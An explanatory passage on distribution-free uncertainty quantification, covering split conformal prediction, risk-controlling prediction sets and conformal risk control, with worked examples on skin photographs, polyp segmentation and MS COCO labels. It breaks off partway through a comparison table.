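# Risk-controlling prediction sets and conformal risk control, and their use when people review the candidates

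## What a prediction set is and what its guarantee promises

A prediction set is a set of candidate answers that a model returns for one input, in place of a single best answer. Often a person then examines the candidates. For example, a model might mark spots on a chest scan as possible tumours, and a busy radiologist might look only at those spots. She can dismiss a harmless spot in seconds, but she will miss any tumour the model left unmarked. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) describes the same asymmetry in legal discovery and in the screening of studies for medical reviews, where a relevant item missing from the candidates is unavailable to every later stage, while a superfluous one takes time to read but destroys no information.

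Marking more spots misses fewer tumours but creates more work. Two methods manage this trade-off by adjusting the size of the sets until a chosen error stays below a chosen level. The guarantee is proven for any model and any finite amount of data. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) proposed one method, and *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proposed the other. The reason for the guarantee is easiest to see in split conformal prediction, a simpler related method.

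Most models already give each candidate a number, such as an estimated probability that a spot is a tumour. A prediction set contains the candidates whose number is good enough, as determined by a threshold written λ. By convention, raising λ can add candidates to the set but never remove them, and statisticians call such a family of sets nested. For example, the set might contain every candidate with an estimated probability of at least 1 − λ.

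Choosing λ requires a calibration set and a loss. The calibration set consists of labelled examples (inputs with known true answers) that were not used in training. A model tends to do better on its own training examples than on new cases, so a threshold tuned on those examples would be too strict for new cases. The loss is a number that measures how bad a given set is for a given true answer, and the risk is the average loss over the population of future cases. The simplest loss is 1 if the set omits the true answer and 0 otherwise. With this loss, the risk is the probability of a miss, and one minus the risk is the coverage, the probability that the set contains the true answer.

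Data are exchangeable if their joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pile, although those are not independent.

### Split conformal prediction

The user picks α, the highest probability of a miss they will tolerate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) gives roughly the following recipe.

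1. Train a model and leave it alone from then on.
2. Choose a score s(x, y) that is larger when the answer y fits the input x worse. A common choice is one minus the model's estimated probability for y.
3. Compute the score of the true answer for each of the n calibration cases.
4. Sort these n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
5. For a new input x, return every y whose score is at most the threshold.

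Suppose a model identifies skin conditions from photographs, and nine calibration photographs give the scores 0.03, 0.08, 0.11, 0.19, 0.24, 0.35, 0.47, 0.62 and 0.91. With α = 0.2, k is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth smallest score is 0.62. The set for a new photograph then contains every condition with a model probability of at least 0.38. If the model gives eczema 0.45, psoriasis 0.40, ringworm 0.12 and melanoma 0.03, the set is eczema and psoriasis.

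The set contains the true condition with a probability of at least 80% because of how the scores rank. The new photograph's true condition also has a score, though nobody can compute it yet, which makes ten scores in all. If the ten cases are exchangeable and no two scores tie, the new score is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. It is at most 0.62, the eighth smallest of the other nine scores, exactly when it is among the eight smallest of the ten, which happens with probability 8/10.

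The same counting argument works for any n. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) shows that without ties the coverage is exactly k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Ties can only raise the coverage. The threshold of 0.62 covers eight of the nine calibration cases, or 89%, but the guarantee for the new case is only 80% because the new score may be larger than every calibration score.

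A guarantee can hold and still be useless when the calibration set is very small. With nine cases and α = 0.05, the threshold should be the tenth smallest of nine scores. No such score exists, so the threshold becomes infinite and every prediction set contains every condition. At this α, at least 19 calibration cases are needed before a set can leave out any condition.

The coverage guarantee holds even if the model is poor. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that scores of pure noise would still give valid coverage, because the sets would be random selections of labels large enough to contain the right one as often as required. A better model gives smaller sets at the same coverage. For a person who has to go through the candidates, most of the practical value is in these smaller sets, but the theorem does not limit their size.

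### When the answer is itself a set

Each skin photograph in this example has one correct condition. In other tasks the true answer is a set of items, such as several tumours on a chest scan or the cars and people in a street photograph. Coverage then requires the prediction set to contain all of them, so a set with nine of ten true items counts as a miss, the same as a set with none.

If a model catches each of ten findings with probability 95%, and its misses are independent, it catches all ten only about 60% of the time. To catch all ten 90% of the time, it would have to catch each one with a probability of nearly 99%. The threshold has to go up a long way for that, which admits many wrong candidates along with the last few true ones. Using the same model on a large collection of everyday photographs with eighty categories of object, Bates and colleagues tuned some sets to contain all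 the true labels with 90% probability and others to contain 90% of the true labels on average. The sets tuned to contain all the true labels were larger.

The natural repair is to give partial credit. For a prediction set C and a set of true items Y, let the loss be the share of true items that C leaves out:

loss = 1 − |C ∩ Y| / |Y|

where the bars count items. Nine findings out of ten now give a loss of 0.1. The average of this loss over future cases is the false negative rate (FNR), and recall is one minus the FNR. Other losses suit other purposes. In a stylised example of brain scans, Bates and colleagues charge 100 for leaving out a stroke and 0.1 for leaving out the label "normal", so that the sets grow where an omission would hurt.

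Both of these losses are monotone, meaning they never rise when the set grows, and both methods rely on that property. The false discovery rate (FDR), the average share of returned items that are wrong, is not monotone because it can rise or fall as the set grows.

A loss that gives partial credit, such as the FNR, doesn't show how misses are spread across scans. A model with an FNR of 10% might miss one finding in ten on every scan, or find everything on nine scans and nothing on the tenth. A radiologist would want to know which, but the bound is the same for both. Choosing a loss means judging what counts as harm in the application, and the guarantee applies to whatever loss the user chooses, even a poor one.

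### Two forms of guarantee

The threshold computed from the calibration set, λ̂, depends on which cases were randomly drawn, so "the risk is at most α" can mean two things.

A guarantee in expectation means that the risk is at most α on average over calibration sets and test cases together:

E[ loss of the set at λ̂ for a new case ] ≤ α

Split conformal prediction gives this kind of guarantee for coverage, and conformal risk control gives it for any bounded monotone loss.

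A high-probability guarantee separates the two sources of chance. Write R(λ̂) for the average loss over all future cases once the threshold is in place. The guarantee is then

P( R(λ̂) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ

where the probability is over the draw of the calibration set alone. Risk-controlling prediction sets have this form, which Bates and colleagues obtain from an upper confidence bound on the risk. They suggest 10% as a representative value of δ. Their theorem assumes independent draws from one distribution, a little more than the exchangeability that suffices for the guarantee in expectation.

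In the example of the nine photographs, if the cases are independent draws and no scores tie, the threshold's coverage over repeated draws of nine cases follows a Beta(8, 2) distribution, whose mean is 80%. About 44% of such calibration sets lead to a threshold with coverage below 80%, and about 7% lead to coverage below 60%. This is consistent with the guarantee in expectation, because the sets that lead to higher coverage offset those that lead to lower coverage.

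A more cautious user could take the largest of the nine scores, 0.91, as the threshold. Coverage then falls below 80% with probability 0.8⁹, or about 13%. This is a high-probability guarantee with α = 0.2 and δ of about 0.13. Bringing δ down to 0.1 in the same way requires eleven cases. With nine cases, the average coverage is now 90%, ten points more than the user asked for, so the sets are larger. *Conformal Policy Control*, a 2026 paper on limiting the risk of automated agents, notes that guarantees in expectation typically give tighter control.

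The average and high-probability guarantees differ less as the calibration set grows. For a target of 90% and a thousand calibration cases, Angelopoulos and Bates find that the coverage of a given threshold typically lies between 88% and 92%. When calibration cases are scarce, a hospital that calibrates once and keeps the threshold for years has good reason to want the high-probability guarantee, because an average over all possible calibration sets doesn't protect it if its own set happens to produce a threshold with low coverage.

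The two forms come from different traditions. Risk-controlling prediction sets extend tolerance regions from coverage to other losses. Samuel Wilks and others worked out tolerance regions in the 1940s. These regions contain a stated share of a population with a stated confidence, and the calculation with the largest of nine scores uses the same kind of reasoning. Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed in the late 1990s. The split version of conformal prediction followed in 2002.

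### What the average leaves open

Both guarantees are about averages over many future cases, and the guarantee in expectation also averages over many calibration draws. Neither is a promise about any single case. In the skin example, suppose the model gives four conditions the probabilities 0.30, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.15. None reaches 0.38, so the set is empty and certain to miss the true condition. The 80% figure still holds because it averages over difficult photographs like this one and easy ones.

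In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point to applied papers that misread the guarantee by presenting conformal sets as "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty. They compare this to the common mistake of reading a 95% confidence interval as a statement about one particular interval.

Sets can also fail for a whole group while meeting the overall guarantee. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. Sets that always contain the truth for A and never for B have 90% coverage. A high-probability guarantee does not fix this, because it bounds the same pooled average with more confidence. In *When accuracy hides risk* (2026), a study of surgical videos, the error rate on videos that experts disputed stayed at 0.17 to 0.18 after the switch to such a guarantee, against an overall target of 0.10.

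### When the guarantee is what the user needs

A bound on average omissions can be exactly the guarantee a user needs or only a technical fact about an intermediate step. This depends on four conditions, which real uses meet to very different degrees.

A bound on the false negative rate (FNR) is appropriate only when missing a correct candidate is the more serious error. It limits the share of correct candidates that are missed but does not limit the number of wrong ones included, so returning every possible candidate satisfies it. That is tolerable when a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm at a glance. If each false alarm leads to a biopsy, the bound addresses only part of the harm.

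The guarantee covers what the model leaves out of the set. This equals what the whole process loses at that stage only if reviewers look at nothing outside the set. A radiologist who reads the entire scan may find a tumour that the model did not mark, or the marks may draw her attention away from one she would have found unaided. The final miss rate therefore depends on how she works with the marks, and someone has to measure it separately.

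Reviewers must then be able to reject wrong candidates with little effort. Bates and colleagues write that a doctor could "safely exclude diagnoses outside the set and test for those within". The effort this testing takes depends on the review burden, meaning how many candidates, or what share of cases, a person must examine, and neither guarantee limits that burden. Reviewers must also reject candidates reliably, because the guarantee does not cover a true candidate that a tired reviewer dismisses. The set alone gives them little help because, as Hullman and colleagues observe, it does not indicate which of its members are more credible.

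Finally, the labelled calibration cases have to resemble the future ones. The formal version of this assumption is exchangeability, and applying the formula carefully does not make it true. A new scanner or a different mix of patients can break it. The labels must also be complete. If experts only labelled the spots that an earlier model had marked, the calibration set omits the tumours that model overlooked, and the measured FNR will be lower than the true one. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a strict version of this point, that labels from inside the candidate set alone cannot certify any non-trivial bound on what lies outside it.

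## Finding polyps in endoscopy images: risk-controlling prediction sets

A polyp is a growth on the lining of the bowel. Most polyps are harmless, but some turn into cancer, so doctors search for them with a camera during a colonoscopy and remove any they find. A segmentation model takes a camera image and marks the pixels that look like part of a polyp. Each pixel is a candidate, and the marked area is the prediction set. Bates and colleagues used this task as one of five tests of risk-controlling prediction sets, the method with the high-probability guarantee.

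### A loss that counts every polyp equally

The model was PraNet, a 2020 neural network for outlining polyps. It gives every pixel a score between 0 and 1. Common practice is to mark all pixels above an ad hoc cut-off, which the 2021 method replaces with a calibrated one. At threshold λ, the set contains every pixel with a score of at least 1 − λ. These sets are nested, and at λ = 1 the set is the whole image.

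Before applying the threshold, Bates and colleagues rescale the scores by finding local peaks and dividing the scores in each region by the highest score there. Suppose an image has one obvious polyp with a peak score of 0.95 and a faint one with a peak of 0.3. After rescaling, both peaks are 1, and a fairly strict threshold still keeps part of the faint polyp. The rescaling uses only the image, not the true outline, so the guarantee still holds as long as nobody tunes the rescaling on the calibration images.

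A plain false negative rate would count missed pixels over the whole image. Take an image with a polyp of 9,000 pixels and another of 1,000, and a set that covers the first completely and the second not at all. The set misses 10% of the polyp pixels, which looks tolerable, but it has lost one of two polyps. Bates and colleagues therefore compute the missed share for each polyp separately and average over the m polyps in the image:

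loss = (1/m) × Σ (pixels of polyp k outside the set) / (pixels of polyp k)

In the example, the loss is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. The loss is monotone, and it is zero when the set is the whole image.

The formula is undefined for an image without a polyp, and the test data consisted of segmented polyps, so the risk is an average over images that contain a polyp. It does not measure how much healthy tissue the model would mark in the other frames of a colonoscopy, which may be most of the review burden for a doctor watching the screen.

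### Choosing the threshold

For every λ, the calibration images give an average loss, written R̂(λ). This is only an estimate of the true risk R(λ), and it may be too low by luck. The method therefore works with an upper confidence bound, written R̂⁺(λ), which is the estimate plus a margin. For any one λ fixed in advance, the bound has to satisfy

P( R(λ) ≤ R̂⁺(λ) ) ≥ 1 − δ

The procedure is then short.

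1. Choose α and δ before looking at the calibration results.
2. Start at the largest λ, where the set is the whole image and the loss is zero.
3. Lower λ in small steps and compute the bound at each step.
4. Stop when the bound is no longer below α, and keep the last λ that passed.

Formally, λ̂ is the smallest λ such that R̂⁺(λ′) < α for every λ′ ≥ λ. The condition covers every λ′ ≥ λ because the bound can rise and fall as λ decreases. If it rises above α at λ = 0.6 and falls below α again at λ = 0.5, the procedure has already stopped and doesn't consider λ = 0.5.

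### Why a bound at one threshold at a time is enough

For a monotone loss, the scan can check hundreds of thresholds and keep the smallest one that passes, and the probability that the chosen threshold's risk exceeds the target is still at most δ. This holds even though the bound at each threshold is too low with probability up to δ, so at least one of the hundreds of bounds might be too low.

Let λ* be the smallest threshold whose true risk is at most α. Its value is unknown, but it depends only on the model and the population, not on the calibration sample. Since the loss is monotone, the risk never rises as λ rises. Every threshold below λ* is therefore unsafe, with a risk above α, and every threshold above it is safe.

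Suppose the procedure ends on an unsafe threshold, meaning λ̂ is below λ*. The scan must have passed λ* on its way down, so the bound at λ* was below α. If the risk varies continuously with λ, the true risk at λ* is exactly α, which means the bound there was below the true risk. This happens with probability at most δ, so the final risk is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. Bates and colleagues note that minor modifications remove the need for continuity.

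Errors at other thresholds don't affect the guarantee, because the procedure can't reach an unsafe threshold without first passing λ*. If the loss were not monotone, safe and unsafe thresholds could alternate and this proof would fail. Bates and colleagues thought such cases would need a bound valid for all thresholds at once. Einbinder, Ringel and Romano later proved in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) that a scan in a fixed order remains valid for them too.

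The proof doesn't depend on how the model was trained. A hospital can therefore take a model trained on patients in another country and calibrate it on its own images, and the guarantee holds for its own patients. But the calibration images must be drawn independently, and successive frames from one colonoscopy video show the same polyp from almost the same angle. A thousand frames from fifty patients thus carry much less information than a thousand frames from a thousand patients, though the formulas for the margin would treat them as equal.

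### How large the margin has to be

The simplest margin comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. If n independent losses lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their average falls short of the true risk by x or more is at most exp(−2nx²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for x gives

R̂⁺(λ) = R̂(λ) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the margin is √(2.303/2,000), or about 0.034. With α = 0.1, the loss on the calibration images must therefore be below about 0.066, so the threshold must miss less than 7% on those images to support a guarantee of 10% on future ones. With 10,000 images, the permitted loss rises to 0.089. With 115 or fewer, the margin alone exceeds 0.1, so no threshold passes and the method marks the whole image. Requiring more confidence increases the margin comparatively little. At δ = 0.01, the margin for 1,000 images is 0.048.

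Bates and colleagues present this bound only as an illustration, because it is looser than it needs to be. It allows for a variance of 0.25, the largest possible for losses between 0 and 1, whereas losses with a mean of 0.1 can have a variance of at most 0.09. A sharper inequality from the same 1963 paper takes the mean into account. So does an inequality by Vidmantas Bentkus (2004), which shows that a low average is at most e (about 2.72) times as likely as it would be if every loss were 0 or 1. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound uses whichever of the two is tighter. In the example with 1,000 images, it raises the permitted calibration loss from 0.066 to about 0.082.

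If the loss is always 0 or 1, as with plain coverage, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution, so no inequality is needed. The exact bound is the largest risk at which the observed number of misses or fewer would have a probability of at least δ. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which Bates and colleagues say should always be used for binary losses. The table below shows how many misses each rule allows among 1,000 calibration cases, for α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1. The last row is split conformal prediction, whose guarantee holds only in expectation.

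| Rule | Misses accepted in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Simple Hoeffding bound | 66 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus bound | 82 |
| Exact binomial bound | 87 |
| Split conformal prediction | 99 |

The exact bound also works with far fewer cases than the simple Hoeffding bound. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) gives the minimum number of cases as ln δ / ln(1 − α), rounded up, if the calibration set contains no misses. For α = δ = 0.1, that is 22 cases, against 116 for the Hoeffding bound. A table in the same paper shows how the exact bound rises with the number of misses. With 300 cases and δ = 0.1, it is 0.008 for no misses, 0.051 for ten and 0.089 for twenty.

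### Betting against a risk

The polyp loss can be a fraction, not just 0 or 1. On many images the set misses a little of a polyp's edge, so the loss is small. When losses vary little from image to image, their average is a very good estimate of the risk, but the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound can't take advantage of the low variation. For such losses, Bates and colleagues recommend a bound derived from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*.

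The idea is to test a candidate value R for the risk by gambling against it. A statistician starts with one unit of money and goes through the calibration losses one at a time. At each loss L, the money is multiplied by

1 − ν(L − R)

where ν is a stake between 0 and 1 that may depend on earlier losses but not on the current one. If the true risk is R, each round is fair and the money stays the same on average. By a result known as Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. So if the money does exceed 1/δ, which is 10 for δ = 0.1, the statistician can reject R. The upper confidence bound is the smallest R that the data reject in this way.

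The variance of the losses affects how many calibration images are needed. Suppose every image has a loss of exactly 0.05, and the statistician bets against a risk of 0.1. With the largest stake, ν = 1, each image multiplies the money by 1.05, and it passes 10 after 48 images. Now suppose that one image in twenty has a loss of 1 and the others have a loss of 0. The average loss is still 0.05, but with a stake of 1, a single loss of 1 would wipe out nine tenths of the money. Even with the best fixed stake (about 0.56), the statistician needs about 138 images to pass 10. The recommended bound sets its stakes from a running estimate of the variance, so the stakes are larger when losses vary less.

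Bates and colleagues compared the bounds on simulated losses, repeating each setting a million times. The betting bound was the tightest for all the non-binary distributions they tried, and about as tight as Hoeffding–Bentkus for binary ones. They also tried a bound based on the central limit theorem, which treats the average loss as normally distributed. The true risk exceeded this bound more often than δ allows when the risk was small and the sample was not large.

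Statisticians have continued to sharpen these bounds. Alvarez (2024), in *A distribution-free valid p-value for finite samples of bounded random variables*, derived one from a different inequality. His table is for 100 calibration examples and α = 0.1, where the new bound improves on the sharper Hoeffding bound only for some values of δ. At δ = 0.05 it allows a calibration loss of 0.040, compared with about 0.035 for the Hoeffding bound, but at δ = 0.1 it allows 0.040 and the Hoeffding bound allows 0.042. *STaR-Bets* (2025) proposes a betting scheme for small samples, arguing that earlier schemes pursued an objective that doesn't give the narrowest intervals there. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) derives its bets from an idealised normal experiment. It identifies an interval that Norbert Gaffke proposed in 2005, rather than any betting method, as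 the previous best performer.

For the polyp task, tighter bounds can help only so much. If the losses have a standard deviation of 0.2, the normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.008 for 1,000 images, which leaves a permitted loss of about 0.092. The simple Hoeffding bound permits 0.066. Replacing it with a good bound closes most of that gap, so later refinements can add only a little. They matter more when there are only one or two hundred labelled images.

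All of these bounds need a known upper limit on the loss. Suppose the loss were the distance from the truth to the nearest point in the set, which has no upper limit. A one-in-a-million case could then have a loss of a billion, which would add 1,000 to the risk, and the case would almost certainly be absent from the calibration set. Bates and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any valid upper bound for such losses must be infinite with probability at least 1 − δ. One option is to assume a limit on the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. The user must then defend that limit on other grounds, or estimate it from the data and give up the strict guarantee.

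### The result on polyp images

Bates and colleagues combined several public collections of endoscopy images, with a total of 1,781 examples of segmented polyps. In each run, they used a random 1,000 for calibration and the rest for testing, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1. Over the random splits, the risk stayed at the desired level, and the marked area was on average about as large as the polyps.

The second finding, that the sets were small, is more informative than the first. A theorem already guarantees the first if the images are independent draws, and random splitting makes the calibration and test images alike. The size of the sets depends on the model, and PraNet was good enough to keep them small. PraNet and the other models in the 2021 paper are now old, so these sizes don't show how large the sets would need to be with current models.

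As with the findings on a chest scan, the average loss doesn't show whether the sets miss a small part of every polyp or all of a few. The guarantee does limit complete misses somewhat, since a risk of at most 0.1 means that the set misses every polyp pixel in at most one image in ten, and at least half of the average polyp in at most one in five. A hospital that cares more about finding polyps than about outlining them would do better with a binary loss that is 1 when the set contains no pixel of at least one polyp. Then α would limit the share of images with a completely missed polyp, and the exact binomial bound would apply.

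Later work on similar images suggests that misses cluster. *ReCIRC* (Marcondes e Resende, Graziadei and colleagues, 2026) calibrated a single threshold for PraNet on pooled polyp data and sorted the test images by how uncertain the model was. The average share of missed polyp pixels was 0.09, within the target of 0.10, but in the worst group it was 0.39. *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control* (Combes, Coeurjolly and Dervillé, 2026) used another model and sorted images by polyp size instead. The overall loss was 0.083, but it was about 0.25 in the worst of the three size groups. The two groups with the larger polyps exceeded the target. The largest polyps made up only 5% of the images, so even a bad result there hardly changes the average.

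Both teams calibrated for a guarantee in expectation, but the problem comes from the single threshold, which risk-controlling prediction sets also use. The teams' remedies differ. Combes and colleagues give rare groups more weight in the calibration loss, which lowered the worst group's risk to about 0.12. This is still slightly above the target because the new guarantee covers a weighted average of the groups rather than each one. They also tried a separate threshold for each polyp size, which performed well on these images. An endoscopy unit would probably struggle to use this method, because someone would have to know the polyp's size before the model had outlined it.

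Marcondes e Resende and colleagues estimate, for each image, how the expected loss falls as the threshold rises. They then pick a threshold per image so that all images have about the same expected loss, and calibrate that common level. The overall guarantee holds even if the estimates are poor. The worst group's loss fell from 0.39 to 0.11, while the average marked area grew by about 45%, from 15,538 to 22,455 pixels. Someone has to review the extra area, so fairness between easy and hard images meant more work. Their method also works with the high-probability calibration of Bates and colleagues, although they did not test this.

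Another response is to bound a risk measure other than the mean. *Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2026) extends the 2021 method to a family of risk measures, some of which weigh the worst cases more heavily, and keeps the high-probability guarantee.

### Which candidates to add first

The guarantee holds for any nested family of sets, so the user can look for a family that reaches the target with fewer candidates. Bates and colleagues propose building the sets greedily. Each candidate's score is the estimated probability that it is the true answer, multiplied by the loss from leaving it out. The procedure adds the candidate with the highest score first, recomputes the scores if the loss depends on what the set already contains, and continues until the remaining scores fall below a cut-off determined by λ.

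In the earlier stylised brain scan example, the loss is 100 for leaving out a stroke and 0.1 for leaving out "normal". If the model gives stroke a probability of 0.02 and normal a probability of 0.9, multiplying each probability by its loss gives 2 for stroke and 0.09 for normal. Stroke therefore enters the set first, although normal is 45 times as likely.

When each answer has a fixed loss and the probabilities are exactly right, this order minimizes the average set size among all rules with the same or lower risk. The proof is an exchange argument. Any other rule must replace some of the greedy rule's candidates with others. Each candidate it adds removes less risk than the cut-off, and each one it drops removed at least that much, so it must add at least as many candidates as it drops to keep the risk from rising.

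A second theorem covers losses that are sums over the missed candidates, such as the polyp loss. Each missed pixel adds 1/(number of polyps × size of its polyp). The best order therefore ranks pixels by their expected contribution to the loss, not by probability alone, so a pixel that may belong to a small polyp should come before an equally probable pixel of a large one. The rescaled PraNet scores do not follow this order exactly, because they rank faint polyps higher, and these may or may not be small.

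Real models only estimate the probabilities, so the greedy order is no longer optimal, but the risk guarantee still holds. Bates and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They gave each category a random loss between 0 and 1, calibrated on 30,000 photographs and evaluated on another 20,000. Over 100 random splits, the method controlled the risk at 0.1 with sets of reasonable size. As the paper defines them, the sets were built by ranking categories by probability, ignoring their different losses. The test therefore confirms that calibration works with an imperfect order, but it doesn't measure how much smaller the greedy order would have made the sets.

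### When labels are scarce

Too few calibration images make the sets larger than they need to be. Bates and colleagues (2021) call a calibration set sufficient when the upper bound is within 10% of the true risk. In their simulations of bounded losses, this took around 1,000 cases for a risk of 0.1, a few thousand for 0.01 and about 10,000 for 0.001. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes a typical choice as 10/α to 100/α points, or 100 to 1,000 for a target risk α of 0.1. At that target, 100 points are too few for the simple Hoeffding bound to work at all, but 1,000 agrees with the figure from Bates and colleagues.

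The protein experiment shows what happens below this range. The first version of AlphaFold predicted the distances between pairs of residues (the building blocks of a protein), and the prediction set was a range for each distance. The loss was the average distance by which the true values fell outside their ranges, and the target was 2 ångströms. The experiment had only 71 proteins and used 35 of them for calibration. The model's distances ran from 2 to 20 ångströms, so a loss could be as large as 18. The simple Hoeffding margin for 35 cases is therefore about 3.3 ångströms, which is above the target even with zero loss on the calibration proteins.

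Bates and colleagues called the finite-sample bounds "hopelessly conservative" here and reported only the normal approximation, which nearly controlled the risk. They took this as encouraging for small calibration sets. The evidence is thin because they didn't have the true distances and drew substitutes at random from AlphaFold's own predicted distributions. The experiment therefore couldn't capture the ways real proteins can deviate from those distributions.

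Labels for polyps are expensive, since an expert has to draw each outline, while unlabelled images are plentiful. Einbinder and colleagues use both. A model guesses the missing labels, and the risk estimate has two parts:

estimated risk = average loss on the unlabelled cases, using guessed labels + average of (loss with the true label − loss with the guessed label) on the labelled cases

The second part corrects the first. If the guesses make the loss look too small by 0.03 on average, the correction from the labelled cases adds 0.03 back on average. The estimate is therefore right on average however bad the guesses are, but its precision depends on them. When the guesses are good, the differences in the second part are mostly zero, so a few labelled cases are enough to estimate their average. Bad guesses can make the estimate noisier than one from the labelled cases alone.

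The scan then uses a confidence bound on this estimate instead of the ordinary bound. For a general loss, Einbinder and colleagues attach a separate block of unlabelled cases to each labelled case, which gives n independent numbers for the betting bound. For a binary loss, they split δ between the two parts of the estimate, compute an exact binomial bound for each, and add the bounds. With few labelled cases, they assigned 0.01 of the total δ of 0.1 to the unlabelled part and 0.09 to the labelled part.

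They tested this on ImageNet with a classifier whose top guess is right about 81% of the time, aiming for 85% coverage with 90% confidence. The binary version gave the least conservative valid sets with few labelled photographs, and the general version overtook it with more. Two shortcuts failed. Treating the guesses as true labels pushed coverage below the target, because the classifier's top guess is always easier to cover than the true label. With 130 labelled photographs, the normal approximation fell below 85% coverage in 18% of the splits, though the guarantee allows only 10%. This is evidence against relying on the normal approximation for small calibration sets, despite the protein result.

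How much guessed outlines help with polyps would probably depend on where they come from. If the model being calibrated supplies them, they will mostly lie inside its own prediction sets and have a loss near zero. Nearly all of the risk would then still have to be estimated from the labelled images. A better model that is too slow for live use might be a more helpful source.

A hospital may also want to start with a few hundred labelled images and recalibrate as more arrive. The 2021 guarantee covers only one calibration set of a fixed size. Each recalibration can produce an unsafe threshold with probability up to δ, so over many recalibrations the chance that at least one is unsafe can be far larger than δ. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024) gives a guarantee that holds at all times in the stream simultaneously, and also lets the user decide from an image alone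 whether to label it. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) likewise controls the risk of the entire sequence of prediction sets with high probability, and its risks approach α from below as the calibration set grows.

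## Missing few true labels on average: conformal risk control

Suppose a photo archive wants a list of the objects in each picture. A model proposes labels, and an archivist deletes the wrong ones but doesn't search the picture for objects the model missed. The archive can accept this if the model finds at least 90% of the true labels on average, or equivalently, if its average false negative rate (FNR) is at most 10%.

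A standard test for such models is MS COCO (Microsoft Common Objects in Context), a collection of everyday photographs with labels from 80 object categories. The model estimates a probability for each category, and the prediction set contains every category with a probability of at least 1 − λ. The loss is the share of a photograph's true labels that the set leaves out. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2022, chooses λ so that the loss, averaged over calibration sets and new photographs, stays within the limit.

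### The rule

Write R̂(λ) for the average loss on n calibration photographs and B for the largest possible loss. The method uses the smallest λ for which

(n/(n + 1)) × R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

A share can't exceed 1, so B is 1 here. Multiplying both sides by n + 1 gives a version that is easier to read:

sum of the n calibration losses + B ≤ (n + 1) × α

The method thus treats the new photograph as one more calibration case with the largest possible loss. If no λ meets the condition, the method uses the largest λ, and the set contains all 80 labels.

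With nine calibration photographs and α = 0.2, the nine losses may add up to at most 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1. Suppose that at λ = 0.6 the sets miss one label of two on one photograph, one of three on another and one of four on a third. These losses add up to about 1.08, slightly over the limit. At λ = 0.7 the third photograph's missing label enters its set and the sum falls to 0.83, so the rule gives λ = 0.7 if λ moves in steps of 0.1. A rule for plain coverage would count each of the two remaining incomplete sets as a full miss. It allows only one miss here, so λ would have to be higher.

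### Why the average risk is at most α

The proof compares the chosen threshold λ̂ with one that nobody can compute.

1. Imagine that the true labels of the new photograph were known as well. Let λ′ be the smallest λ at which the average loss over all n + 1 photographs is at most α.
2. The value of λ′ depends on the n + 1 photographs as a group and not on which of them is the new one. If the photographs are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the new one. Its expected loss at λ′ is therefore the average over the group, which is at most α.
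3. The computed λ̂ is never below λ′. The rule uses B in place of the new photograph's actual loss, which is at most B, so any λ that meets the rule's condition also keeps the average over the group at or below α.
4. The loss is monotone, so the new photograph's loss at λ̂ is no larger than its loss at λ′. Its expected value is therefore at most α too.

The theorem also requires that the largest λ meets the target by itself, which is trivial when it returns all 80 labels. The loss must also be continuous from the right, so that the smallest λ exists. The theorem does not depend on the variance of the losses or require choosing a δ. Only Step 4 uses monotonicity, but the guarantee fails if the loss is not monotone.

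If the loss is 1 for any miss and 0 otherwise, the rule becomes split conformal prediction. The number of misses plus one may be at most α(n + 1), so the sets must cover at least (1 − α)(n + 1) calibration cases. The smallest threshold that covers this many is the same one used in the recipe for the skin photographs.

### How close the risk comes to α

A rule that stayed far below α would return larger sets than necessary. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the risk is at least

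α − 2B/(n + 1)

if the cases are independent draws, the losses are never negative, and no single value of λ has a positive probability of being a point where a loss jumps. With 1,000 photographs and α = 0.1, the risk is then between 0.098 and 0.1.

One B/(n + 1) in this formula comes from assuming the worst loss for the new photograph. The other is there because losses fall in steps. When one photograph's missing label enters its set, the average loss over the group can drop by up to B/(n + 1) at once, so at the smallest acceptable λ the average may already be below the limit by that much. The factor of 2 is necessary in general, because some losses bring the risk arbitrarily close to the lower bound, but a factor of 1 is enough for plain coverage.

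Even if the sets miss no labels on the calibration photographs, the condition requires B/(n + 1) ≤ α, so n must be at least B/α − 1. For the share of missing labels, the minimum is 9 photographs at α = 0.1, 99 at α = 0.01 and 999 at α = 0.001. With fewer photographs, every set contains all 80 labels. At these minimums, the sets cannot miss any calibration labels, so a useful calibration set has to be several times larger.

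The rule is equivalent to requiring an average calibration loss of at most α − (B − α)/n. The table compares this limit with the one for the simple Hoeffding version of risk-controlling prediction sets, with α = δ = 0.1.

| Calibration cases | Loss accepted by conformal risk control | Loss accepted under the simple Hoeffding bound |
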